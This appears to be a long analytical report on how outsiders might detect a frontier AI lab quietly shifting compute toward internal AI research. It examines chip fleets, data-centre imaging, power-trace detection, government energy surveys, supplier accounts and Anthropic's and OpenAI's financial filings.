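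The lab could also postpone a large training run. Final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024, but they need many chips at once. Epoch AI measures fleets in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total speed, and estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 103,000 at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. At a steady growth rate, it would have reached about 200,000 in mid-2024. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained from May to September, would then have occupied between a fifth and a half of the fleet.

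Labs inside larger companies can draw on their parent companies' chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google had the equivalent of about 4 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025, and its median estimate for Google DeepMind is 1.6 million. Google could therefore give DeepMind about 2.5 times as much compute without ordering more chips, if it abandoned its cloud customers and recommendation systems. Meta may have already made a smaller shift of this kind. Third parties estimated in mid-2025 that it split its chips about evenly between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Meta then made frontier AI a priority, and Epoch AI considers it plausible that the balance has since tilted that way.

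SpaceX, which owns the lab xAI, rents data centre capacity to Anthropic. Either side may end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026), but Tom's Hardware reports that this right begins after initial periods that run to January and March 2027. If SpaceX took the chips back for its own research, at least one outsider, Anthropic, would have three months' warning.

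### More AI labour from the same chips

The 1/s limit applies to research compute as a whole. Research agents use only part of that compute, so their share can grow by a much larger factor. The hypothetical lab gave its agents five times as many chips by moving a fifth of its fleet.

Cheaper models add to this. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5. It attributed both cuts to lower prices and better efficiency, and said it had preserved its margins. If so, its own cost per task must have fallen about as much as what customers pay. A 40% cut lets the same chips do about 1.7 times as many tasks, so the hypothetical lab's 25,000 chips would do about 8.3 times the work that 5,000 did before.

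Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If that gain applies to running models as well as training them, which is uncertain, the lab's agents could do 15 times the original work after one year and 45 times after two, on 25,000 chips. In a related trend, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card lag the frontier by a year or less on several measures of performance. Small models may do better on benchmarks than in real research, so the practical lag could be longer.

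Moving chips from customers to internal work increases a lab's AI labour once, while efficiency gains compound. An observer who watches for that shift will therefore probably be tracking the smaller source of additional AI labour. These figures also leave out the better work that improved models do on each task.

### What customers would notice

If a lab took computing capacity away from customers, the customers would probably notice before the lab's suppliers did. They might hit usage limits sooner, pay more or wait longer for the next model. But an ordinary chip shortage at the lab would affect them in the same way.

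Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Tighter usage limits on Claude are therefore almost no evidence that Anthropic has redirected computing power to research. Companies with far more hardware also run short. Meta owned more AI compute at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented in total, yet from late that year it signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

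A lab might also raise its prices because its computing costs have risen. The rental price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely reason. A lab that passed this cost on to customers would look like one trying to drive them away. Anthropic instead lowered its prices, which by its own estimate reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Since lower prices attract more use, this is mild evidence that Anthropic was not withdrawing capacity from customers on a large scale.

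Delayed releases are harder to judge, because outsiders seldom know when a model is ready. OpenAI probably finished the main training run for GPT-4.5 in September 2024, and it released the model early the next year. A lab could pass off a delay of a few months as an ordinary gap like that one, or say truthfully that it needed more time for safety tests. Competition discourages long delays, though. Epoch AI thinks strong market pressure is probably why OpenAI didn't train GPT-5 for longer. If a lab kept an excellent model to itself while rivals took its customers, investors would have good reason to ask how the lab was using it.

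The most informative sign would be chip spending growing faster than sales, as it did at Anthropic in the third quarter. Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, to $17.0 billion, while compute and infrastructure expense rose about 78%, to $9.9 billion. Revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, by Sacra's figures. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had returned to an operating loss.

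Anthropic said its compute spending grew faster than its sales because it had bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A premium of about 50% would account for the whole gap. The $5.0 billion would then have bought as much compute as $3.3 billion at contract prices, and capacity would have grown by about 48%, almost exactly as fast as sales. This assumes that Anthropic paid no premium for compute in the second quarter. A smaller premium would leave some additional capacity unexplained, and research agents are one of several possible uses for it.

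Sales growth may have slowed for reasons unrelated to compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests that customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, and he mentions claims of a seasonal dip. But he also describes recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in the same amended filing that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". That warning was better evidence of internal acceleration than the fall in revenue per dollar of compute, which ordinary causes were enough to explain.

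Whether the quarter looks anomalous depends on what it is compared with. Revenue was up 1,127% from the same quarter of 2025 and compute expense was up 382%, so revenue seemed to be growing far faster. The gap was even wider in the second quarter, at 1,368% and 300%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, and it warns that margins may shrink when hardware arrives before the revenue it will support. It also expects to use more short-term compute in the near term. A later quarter in which it did move chips to research could look much the same.

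### The growth that hides a surge

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has directly disclosed its total power capacity over several years. It had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled each year while its power capacity tripled, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

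Growth has continued at about this pace in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute this year, about three times as much as last year. According to figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense in the first nine months of the year was 4.3 times that of the same period in 2025. Epoch AI cites forecasts that each company will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year.

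A lab whose computing power quadruples in a year grows by about 12% a month, so a surge of 10% is less than one month's ordinary growth, and a surge of 50% is three and a half months' growth. Even at a lab that doubles its computing power each year, an extra 10% looks like a delivery that came seven weeks early.

Outside estimates are too imprecise to detect such differences. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 at 1.19 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. Even 40% more than the central estimate would fall within that interval. If a lab raised its compute growth from fourfold to sixfold a year, it would be 22% ahead of its old trend after six months and 50% ahead after twelve. An observer relying on estimates like these might therefore need most of a year to be confident that anything had changed. Satellite images and power records can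 narrow the range for individual sites.

The baseline will probably change as labs take up a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five largest labs together probably used less than half. A lab can therefore still grow faster than the industry by renting chips that others would have used. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, two leading labs start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. As the spare capacity ran out, a lab that wanted to grow faster than chip production would have to outbid its closest rivals, who would have strong reasons to watch for this.

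## What chip orders, buildings and electricity use reveal

A lab that needs more chips also needs buildings to house them and electricity to run them. Large data centres take years to plan and build, and outsiders can watch much of that work. Each sign is more useful the earlier it appears and the more closely an observer can tie it to one lab.

### How early each sign appears

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centres assumes that chips are in use about three months after they are sold. Chips are ordered before they are sold, and Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Memory orders should also give at least three months' warning, because AI chips are packaged with stacks of fast memory. But the chip maker usually buys that memory for many customers at once, so a jump in memory orders rarely points to one lab.

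Builders normally need permits before they start. Most data centres need an air quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute, and the application may include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Permits should therefore give at least as much warning as the time construction takes, which ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Plans can change in that time, as when Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin in January 2025.

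Grid connections also take a long time. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, asked federal regulators in November 2026 to approve a 12-month study process for large new users. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) quotes PJM as saying this "should be twice as fast as the current process", which implies that the studies now take about two years. Building any new lines and substations takes additional time.

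Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent and sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs, so outsiders can spot a site soon after work begins. The largest sites then open in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Cooling units give much less notice; Epoch AI treats units already in place as evidence of the computing power a site uses today. An electricity meter gives no warning, since it registers a load only when the equipment runs.

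Because of these delays, if a lab's research began to accelerate in June, a data centre started that month would open the following summer at the earliest. A data centre that opened in June would reflect what the lab or its landlord had expected one to three and a half years earlier. An observer looking for a response to the acceleration should therefore watch for chips going into buildings that already exist or are nearly finished.

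### From pictures to megawatts

Epoch AI finds AI data centres through company announcements, news reports, social media and satellite images. Large cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the area and confirmed their find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana.

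Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity is a guide to its computing capacity. The researchers count the cooling units and their fans, measure them, and use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. They then apply two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

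IT power is the power that servers and other computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the site's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

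The method can be very accurate. A Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts. But when the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at Fairwater for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method is also hard to apply to Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside but can still hold tens of thousands of chips.

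Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 300 megawatts, that means a range of 214 to 420, so an additional 100 megawatts could easily go unnoticed. Changes at a single site are easier to measure. If a site has 90 chillers and another 30 appear, its cooling capacity has grown by a third, even if the analyst is wrong about how much heat each chiller removes. Other evidence can narrow the range. For each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts and settled on 147.

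The database covered about 45% of the world's working AI compute in November 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. Epoch AI says many sites below 100 megawatts are missing and could add up to a significant amount. A lab could therefore add tens of thousands of chips across several smaller sites without any appearing in the database.

Outsiders may not know who uses a site even when they have measured it well, because rental agreements are often secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* entry lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this "speculative". Outsiders may also struggle to check the estimates. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis provides its model only to paying clients.

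### What 100 megawatts buys

In March 2025, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 chips and drew about 300 megawatts. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so another 100 megawatts would power roughly 67,000 such chips, two thirds as many as the hypothetical lab owns.

The estimated number of chips depends on what the power figure covers. An Nvidia server with eight H100 chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the total to 1.45 kilowatts per chip, close to the Colossus figure. If the 100 megawatts must also cover cooling and other losses, each chip needs between 1.7 and 2.0 kilowatts at peak, and the site can power only 49,000 to 57,000 chips.

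The conversion from power to compute also changes as chips improve. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s on 237 megawatts of IT power. It projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028, which would be 4.5 times the compute on 1.7 times the power. An observer who tracked megawatts and assumed the same chips throughout would miss most of that growth. A lab could also increase its compute without any change in its power supply by replacing old chips with new ones.

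### The turbines in Memphis

Colossus is also the best-known case of outsiders finding something that a lab had not made clear. xAI could not get enough grid power quickly, so it brought in gas turbines. At least 16, with a capacity of 105 megawatts, were at the site by 12 June 2024, according to a letter from US congressman Frank Pallone to Elon Musk (Pallone, 2026). xAI applied for air permits in January 2025, many months after the site had started operating, and for only 15 turbines, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*.

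*New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* describes how the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, and local organisations obtained aerial photographs with help from a group called SouthWings. They counted 35 turbines at xAI's datacenter and sent the evidence to the county health department. The centre also commissioned a flight with a thermal camera in April 2025, which showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat. According to Willison, the mayor of Memphis had said that only 15 were in active use. Willison also quotes the defence that temporary turbines could stay for up to 364 days without a permit.

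The main change afterwards was in xAI's power supply. The Memphis Chamber said in *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts from the grid. About half of the operating turbines would stay until a second substation opened, which the chamber expected in autumn 2025. The chamber didn't attribute the change to the images, and xAI would have wanted the grid connection anyway. A lawyer at the environmental group said in Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* that the health department never stepped in.

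xAI then used the same approach across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In late January 2026, Floodlight's thermal drone filmed unpermitted turbines running there nearly two weeks after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had reiterated that they needed a permit in advance. Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* later put the Southaven array at nearly 500 megawatts and said that the EPA had taken no action.

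The thermal images were good evidence that the turbines were running, but images from one flight can't show how much electricity the turbines produced over a month or what the chips were doing. The images also came ten months after the first 16 turbines were in place. The people who commissioned them were worried about air pollution, and might not have investigated a lab that drew its power from the grid.

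A supplier's order book revealed more about xAI's plans. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reported that xAI accounted for 67% of orders at Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed turbine rental company. xAI's share was about 1,140 megawatts, enough to power 760,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each if every turbine ran at full output.

### Telling one use from another

The 20,000 chips that the hypothetical lab moved to research agents can draw 1.5 kilowatts each, or about 30 megawatts in total, both before and after the move. Their average load may change a little, but an observer looking at a monthly electricity total would have little reason to suspect anything.

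Frequent power readings can help distinguish training from serving users. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls with a regular beat. Serving many users normally doesn't produce this beat, because the mix of requests keeps changing. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter outside a data centre and designed software to follow the beat even as it drifts. With at least two readings a second and an operator who wasn't trying to hide the training, the software detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

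Hiding a training run was difficult in the simulation. The best strategy was to vary the amount of work in each training step, but the software still caught, within a day, 87% of runs that did this. A small real training run using that strategy needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

The main weakness is that Kimpson and colleagues tested the method on modelled power traces, because measurements from whole data centres are proprietary. Some ordinary work, such as evaluating a model on a large batch of questions, may also make power use rise and fall regularly. Batteries that smooth a site's power use could hide the pattern produced by training, and an operator might install them simply to protect the grid.

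The only measurements on real hardware come from a single chip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and recorded five seconds at a time. Across 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. An inspector would need access to the servers to do the same in a data centre.

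The most important question here is whether a lab's chips are serving customers or running research agents, and these methods would not settle it because both are inference. They could even mislead an observer. When the hypothetical lab postponed a training run and gave the chips to research agents, a perfect detector would have found less training and more inference, as if the lab had gained customers. The agents' small experiments do involve training, but they might be hard to pick out among a site's other work.

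Operators hold the detailed power traces, and utilities hold billing records. Billing meters typically average power use over 15 minutes or an hour, which would hide swings that repeat every second. Daily patterns might give a weak clue, since research agents can work through the night while many customers sleep. But a lab can also run customers' less urgent jobs during those hours.

### What officials collect

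The US has no complete federal record of data centres' electricity use. Federal surveys of utilities usually group sales into broad classes such as residential, commercial and industrial, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*. A Harvard-led team estimated that 403 large US data centres used about 82 terawatt-hours in a year, with a range of 68 to 99, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study* (2026). The Virginia facilities' use equalled about 15% of the state's electricity sales. Dominion Energy, the state's largest seller, estimated that data centres bought 28% of the electricity its Virginia subsidiary sold. The two figures cover different areas and facilities, but the gap suggests that outsiders can substantially undercount data centres' electricity use.

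The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, began voluntary pilot surveys in March 2026 and identified 196 companies to approach (EIA, 2026). On 27 November it proposed an annual survey of every data centre with at least 1 megawatt of IT capacity, about 1,400 centres. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency didn't state in the notice whether answers would be mandatory, although it had told senators in April that it planned a mandatory survey. The agency would publish only combined figures.

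Texas has gone further in collecting data on individual projects. Its grid operator, ERCOT, asked developers more than 250 questions on topics such as water, energy and tax breaks, and 95% of the projects replied. By 3 December, only six of more than 400 had agreed to let ERCOT publish their answers, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT had offered to list locations by county instead of exact coordinates, hoping more would agree.

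The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT capacity to report annually. In September 2026 the European Commission proposed public labels grading each site's energy and water efficiency, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). A US bill would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report publicly on their environmental impacts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

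| Scheme | Sites covered | Chips at the threshold, at 1.5 kW each | Timing | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas audit | More than 400 projects | No simple threshold | 2026 | Combined results, and individual answers if developers agree |
| Proposed US survey | 1 MW of IT capacity or more | About 700 | Yearly from 2027, for the previous year | Combined national figures |
| EU reporting | 500 kW of IT capacity or more | About 300 | By 15 May, for the previous year | Efficiency labels for each site, if the proposal takes effect |
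| US environmental bill | More than 50 MW | About 33,000 | Yearly, if it becomes law | Reports without confidential business information |

Some of the reporting thresholds are low enough to include almost any site a frontier lab would use, but the data can arrive late. An increase in electricity use in January 2026 might not reach the EU database until May 2027, 16 months later.

The US may soon track data centers' electricity use more closely. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign media reports, says that Congress passed a bill on 1 December requiring the energy statistics agency to add data centers to its regular survey of utilities. In November, Grist had described the bill as still before the Senate. PJM, a grid operator, has also proposed a registry of users that need 50 megawatts or more at one location. The registry would set a baseline for each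 user, so a large increase at a known site would stand out to PJM.

### When a lab can't get more

Shortages weaken all these signals, because a lab that wants more compute may be unable to get it. Its power use then stays flat no matter how quickly its research agents improve. The unmet demand may still show up as longer queues and higher prices.

Queues for grid connections exaggerate demand. A developer who wants one 300-megawatt site can request a connection in three places and build wherever it gets approval first, so officials would count 900 megawatts. Reforms to discourage speculative projects were gaining ground in 2026 (Martucci, *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, 2026). Six regional grid operators have proposed new rules, such as requiring upfront deposits and proof that a project is ready (Holland & Knight, *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load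 Orders*, 2026). If requests cost more to make, a new one should be better evidence of a real plan.

The US energy department also wants PJM to be able to track whether each project enters service or its developer delays, shrinks or cancels it, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). The aim is to share costs fairly, but the same record would help an observer separate real demand from speculation.

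Prices show that demand exceeds supply, but not which buyer is responsible. PJM failed to buy enough generating capacity to meet its reserve targets in its last two main auctions and planned to buy another 6.8 gigawatts, as Howland reports. The shortfall was largely due to forecast demand from data centres. A review commissioned by the industry's trade group linked roughly half of the recent rise in PJM's capacity prices to data centres, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Data Center Coalition's Josh Levi Manages a New Political Reality* (2026). A sudden increase of 100 megawatts in one lab's demand would equal only 1.5% of PJM's planned 6.8-gigawatt purchase. The rise in chip rental prices in early 2026 is similarly hard to trace to a single lab's research.

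A lab that planned its growth two years ahead can often wait for a grid connection, so a sudden switch to rented turbines suggests that it values speed highly. The reason may be that its research agents have become much more productive. But xAI also rented turbines in 2024, when it was building its first large data centre to catch up with its rivals, so urgency alone is weak evidence that AI is speeding up a lab's own research.

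## What contracts, accounts and fundraising reveal

Contracts, unlike market prices, identify the buyer. A lab that wants more compute has to sign contracts and pay for it, and the payments leave records with banks, investors and suppliers. Once a company sells shares to the public, it also files its accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them.

### Where the money comes from

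A lab can pay for compute with customer revenue, money raised by selling shares, or loans. It can also sign a long-term cloud contract and pay as the capacity arrives, which leaves the supplier to finance the data centre. Some suppliers also invest in the lab.

Anthropic does all of these. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal, announced on 26 October 2026, in which three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom will make up the difference between the equipment's sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. With $40 billion outstanding and a sale price of $20 billion, for example, Broadcom would owe $9 billion. Anthropic can also cover some lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion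 in convertible notes. The interest rate on these notes rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue targets. Broadcom therefore has much more reason to watch Anthropic's sales than the pace of its research.

| Source of money | What it makes known | Who learns first | When the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Customer demand | Managers, then investors | Each quarter if the lab is listed; otherwise mostly through leaks |
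| Private share sale | Sum raised, valuation, the lab's forecasts | Investors in the round | The sum when the lab announces it; the forecasts only if they leak |
| Debt and chip leases | Size of the order, delivery dates | Lenders and guarantors | On announcement, or in a listed partner's accounts |
| Long-term cloud contract | Capacity ordered years ahead | The supplier | In the supplier's next quarterly accounts, often without the customer's name |
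| Supplier investment | The stake, and any purchases tied to it | The supplier | On announcement, or in the supplier's accounts |

### The unnamed customer in Oracle's accounts

Oracle is the best-known case of a supplier's accounts exposing a lab's plans. On 30 June 2025 the cloud company said in an SEC filing that it had signed several large contracts. It expected one of them, with a customer it did not name, to bring in more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 financial year, which begins in June 2027. Oracle's total revenue in the year just ended was about $57 billion.

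Two days later Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had agreed to rent about 4.5 gigawatts from Oracle, and that this deal made up at least part of the contract. The Wall Street Journal identified OpenAI as the $30 billion customer on 21 July, three weeks after the filing. The next day OpenAI announced the 4.5 gigawatts but not the price.

Oracle's quarterly accounts then gave a second clue. Suppliers report their remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue they have not yet earned. If a lab signs a five-year contract for $50 billion, this figure rises by $50 billion immediately, although the supplier earns the revenue only as it delivers. Oracle's total rose from $138 billion at the end of May 2025 to $455 billion at the end of August. It published the August figure on 9 September, and a day later The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of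 computing power from Oracle over about five years. That contract would account for nearly all of the $317 billion increase.

In each case the sum appeared in the accounts, and reporters learned the name from their sources. The payments were not due to start until 2027, so outsiders had about two years' notice of a very large addition to OpenAI's compute. An observer could learn from this how much OpenAI planned to grow, but not whether AI was speeding up its research.

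SpaceX's filing similarly revealed Anthropic's contract to buy computing power from xAI for $1.25 billion a month, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, published in early June 2026. Anthropic's own public filing came almost five months later. By then the contract had grown, and Tom's Hardware put the payments at about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

Smaller purchases are much harder to see. At $13 billion per gigawatt-year, a price explained below, an additional 100 megawatts for five years would cost $6.5 billion, only 1.4% of Oracle's $455 billion in remaining performance obligations. US accounting rules also let suppliers leave contracts of a year or less out of that figure. A lab whose research had suddenly sped up might well buy compute on short contracts to get chips immediately, and those purchases might never show up there as OpenAI's did.

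### What private investors see

Large investors in private companies typically negotiate the right to receive quarterly accounts, audited annual accounts and a budget. They may also have the right to inspect the company's records, though usually not its trade secrets. A lab could easily argue that its compute allocation is a trade secret.

Investors get forecasts early. Anthropic told them its revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was $4.8 billion, according to Augment, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal. It also projected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million. The actual figures were $11.6 billion and $974 million. An investor who compared the forecast with the results would have learned that the business was doing better than planned, but nothing about research agents.

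Outsiders still know OpenAI's finances mainly through leaks. The journalist Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The accounts show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, nearly half of which went to Microsoft. OpenAI has confidentially filed a draft registration statement, but Hindustan Times reported in October that the company had postponed its listing until 2027.

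### What a public listing adds

A company must publish a document called a registration statement before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 and published the statement on 26 October. When the SEC's staff review a registration statement, they can question the company about its accounts. They check what it tells investors but don't judge whether its research is safe.

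The SEC requires a company to publish its registration statement and all confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*). But Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank in the first draft, five confidential amendments and the October version (National Law Review, *Anthropic’s S-1*). It filled in the table on 2 November, facing a deadline of 13 November, when its June accounts would have become too old to use.

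On 29 September, Reuters reported from a confidential version of the filing that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The November total was $895.4 billion, 73% more. The totals use different definitions and cover different periods, so the difference doesn't show how much Anthropic's demand grew, though an outsider might have mistaken it for a surge in demand over five weeks.

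A better comparison tracks purchase commitments alone. Anthropic's rose 5.7-fold in nine months, from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. But its quarterly revenue grew faster, rising eightfold from about $2.1 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. When a lab's compute orders grow more slowly than its sales, investors have little reason to suspect anything other than good business.

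Anthropic's accounts separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of research, but they don't separate spending on research agents from spending on training. The most informative part of the filings was a written statement rather than a figure. On 2 November, the company warned that it might soon meet its own threshold for progress accelerated by AI. Eight days later, it filed another amendment saying it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", according to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The newsletter credits a bot as co-author, but it quotes the amendment and links to it. Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, and said it was not based on what it had observed from current ones.

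No supplier's accounts contained anything like this. But UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company also conceded it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might miss one in future. Investors can't learn about an acceleration from a filing if managers have not yet noticed it.

The updates may also have been this frequent only because Anthropic was selling shares. It had to keep its prospectus accurate during the sale, and it amended it twice in 15 days. A newly listed company normally has 45 days after the end of a quarter to file its accounts, or 90 days after the end of the year. If Anthropic moved chips from customers to research on 1 October 2026, it could wait until 31 March 2027 to file the accounts that covered the change.

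Share sales by senior managers become public much faster, usually within two business days. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, reported selling 830,000 shares on 27 November for about $75 million (Rao 2026, *Form 4*). He still held about 2 million shares directly and options on millions more. Managers often sell shares when they first become able to, and outsiders can't infer anything about the state of the company's research from a sale of this size.

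### Whether a lab must return to investors

An accelerating lab would be easier to detect if it had to keep raising money from investors. Its need for outside money depends on the cost of compute and how much of its income is already committed.

If OpenAI pays Oracle $300 billion over five years for 4.5 gigawatts, it pays about $13 billion per gigawatt each year. In 2025 it reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing for an average of about 1.1 gigawatts, or about $14 billion per gigawatt, if capacity grew steadily over the year. The "more than $30 billion a year" in Oracle's June filing would imply only about $7 billion per gigawatt, but that figure was a minimum and may have described the contract before it reached its full size. The calculations below use $13 billion.

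Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion annualized. According to The Tribune, it spent $9.9 billion on compute that quarter and had $2.5 billion in adjusted operating income, which leaves out certain non-cash costs. Together, these amounts equal about 73% of revenue, the share that was available for compute. The rest went on salaries, sales and other costs.

Most of that money is already committed. Anthropic's commitments for the next 12 months come to $69.8 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At $13 billion per gigawatt, that would rent about 5.4 gigawatts for a year, in line with forecasts that Anthropic will have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. The table below shows how much more capacity Anthropic could rent from revenue alone, assuming 73% of revenue remains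 available.

| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue over 12 months | Available for compute | Left after commitments | Extra capacity for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $67.8 billion | $49.6 billion | −$20.2 billion | None |
| 10% | $86.6 billion | $63.3 billion | −$6.5 billion | None |
| 20% | $109.2 billion | $79.9 billion | $10.1 billion | 0.8 gigawatts |
| 47%, as in the third quarter | $194.6 billion | $142.3 billion | $72.5 billion | 5.6 gigawatts |

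Anthropic's revenue has to grow by about 14% a quarter to cover what it has already ordered. With 20% growth, it could rent another 0.8 gigawatts, enough for about 500,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. If growth stayed at 47%, it could roughly double its capacity, but few companies sustain that pace. The table is somewhat optimistic because the commitments leave out deals without a fixed price, under which Anthropic may pay another $150 billion to $175 billion in total, and because short-term compute would cost more than $13 billion per gigawatt.

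So revenue alone may not pay for a large acceleration, but Anthropic has also raised money from investors. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. The share sale in November brought in about $91.6 billion before fees, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde*. Gerke reports in *Anthropic peilt 1,4 Billionen US-Dollar Bewertung an* that chip and cloud suppliers agreed to buy another $26 billion of non-voting shares. Together, these come to about $249 billion.

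Suppose Anthropic's revenue stopped growing but it still rented another 5.4 gigawatts, doubling the capacity its commitments pay for. In the first year it would use $20 billion of its cash to meet existing commitments and $70 billion for the additional capacity, leaving about $159 billion. Its commitments then rise. It expects to incur $447.5 billion before December 2030, or roughly $116 billion a year after the first 12 months if it spreads the payments evenly. The second year would therefore use about $137 billion more, and the cash would run out early in the third.

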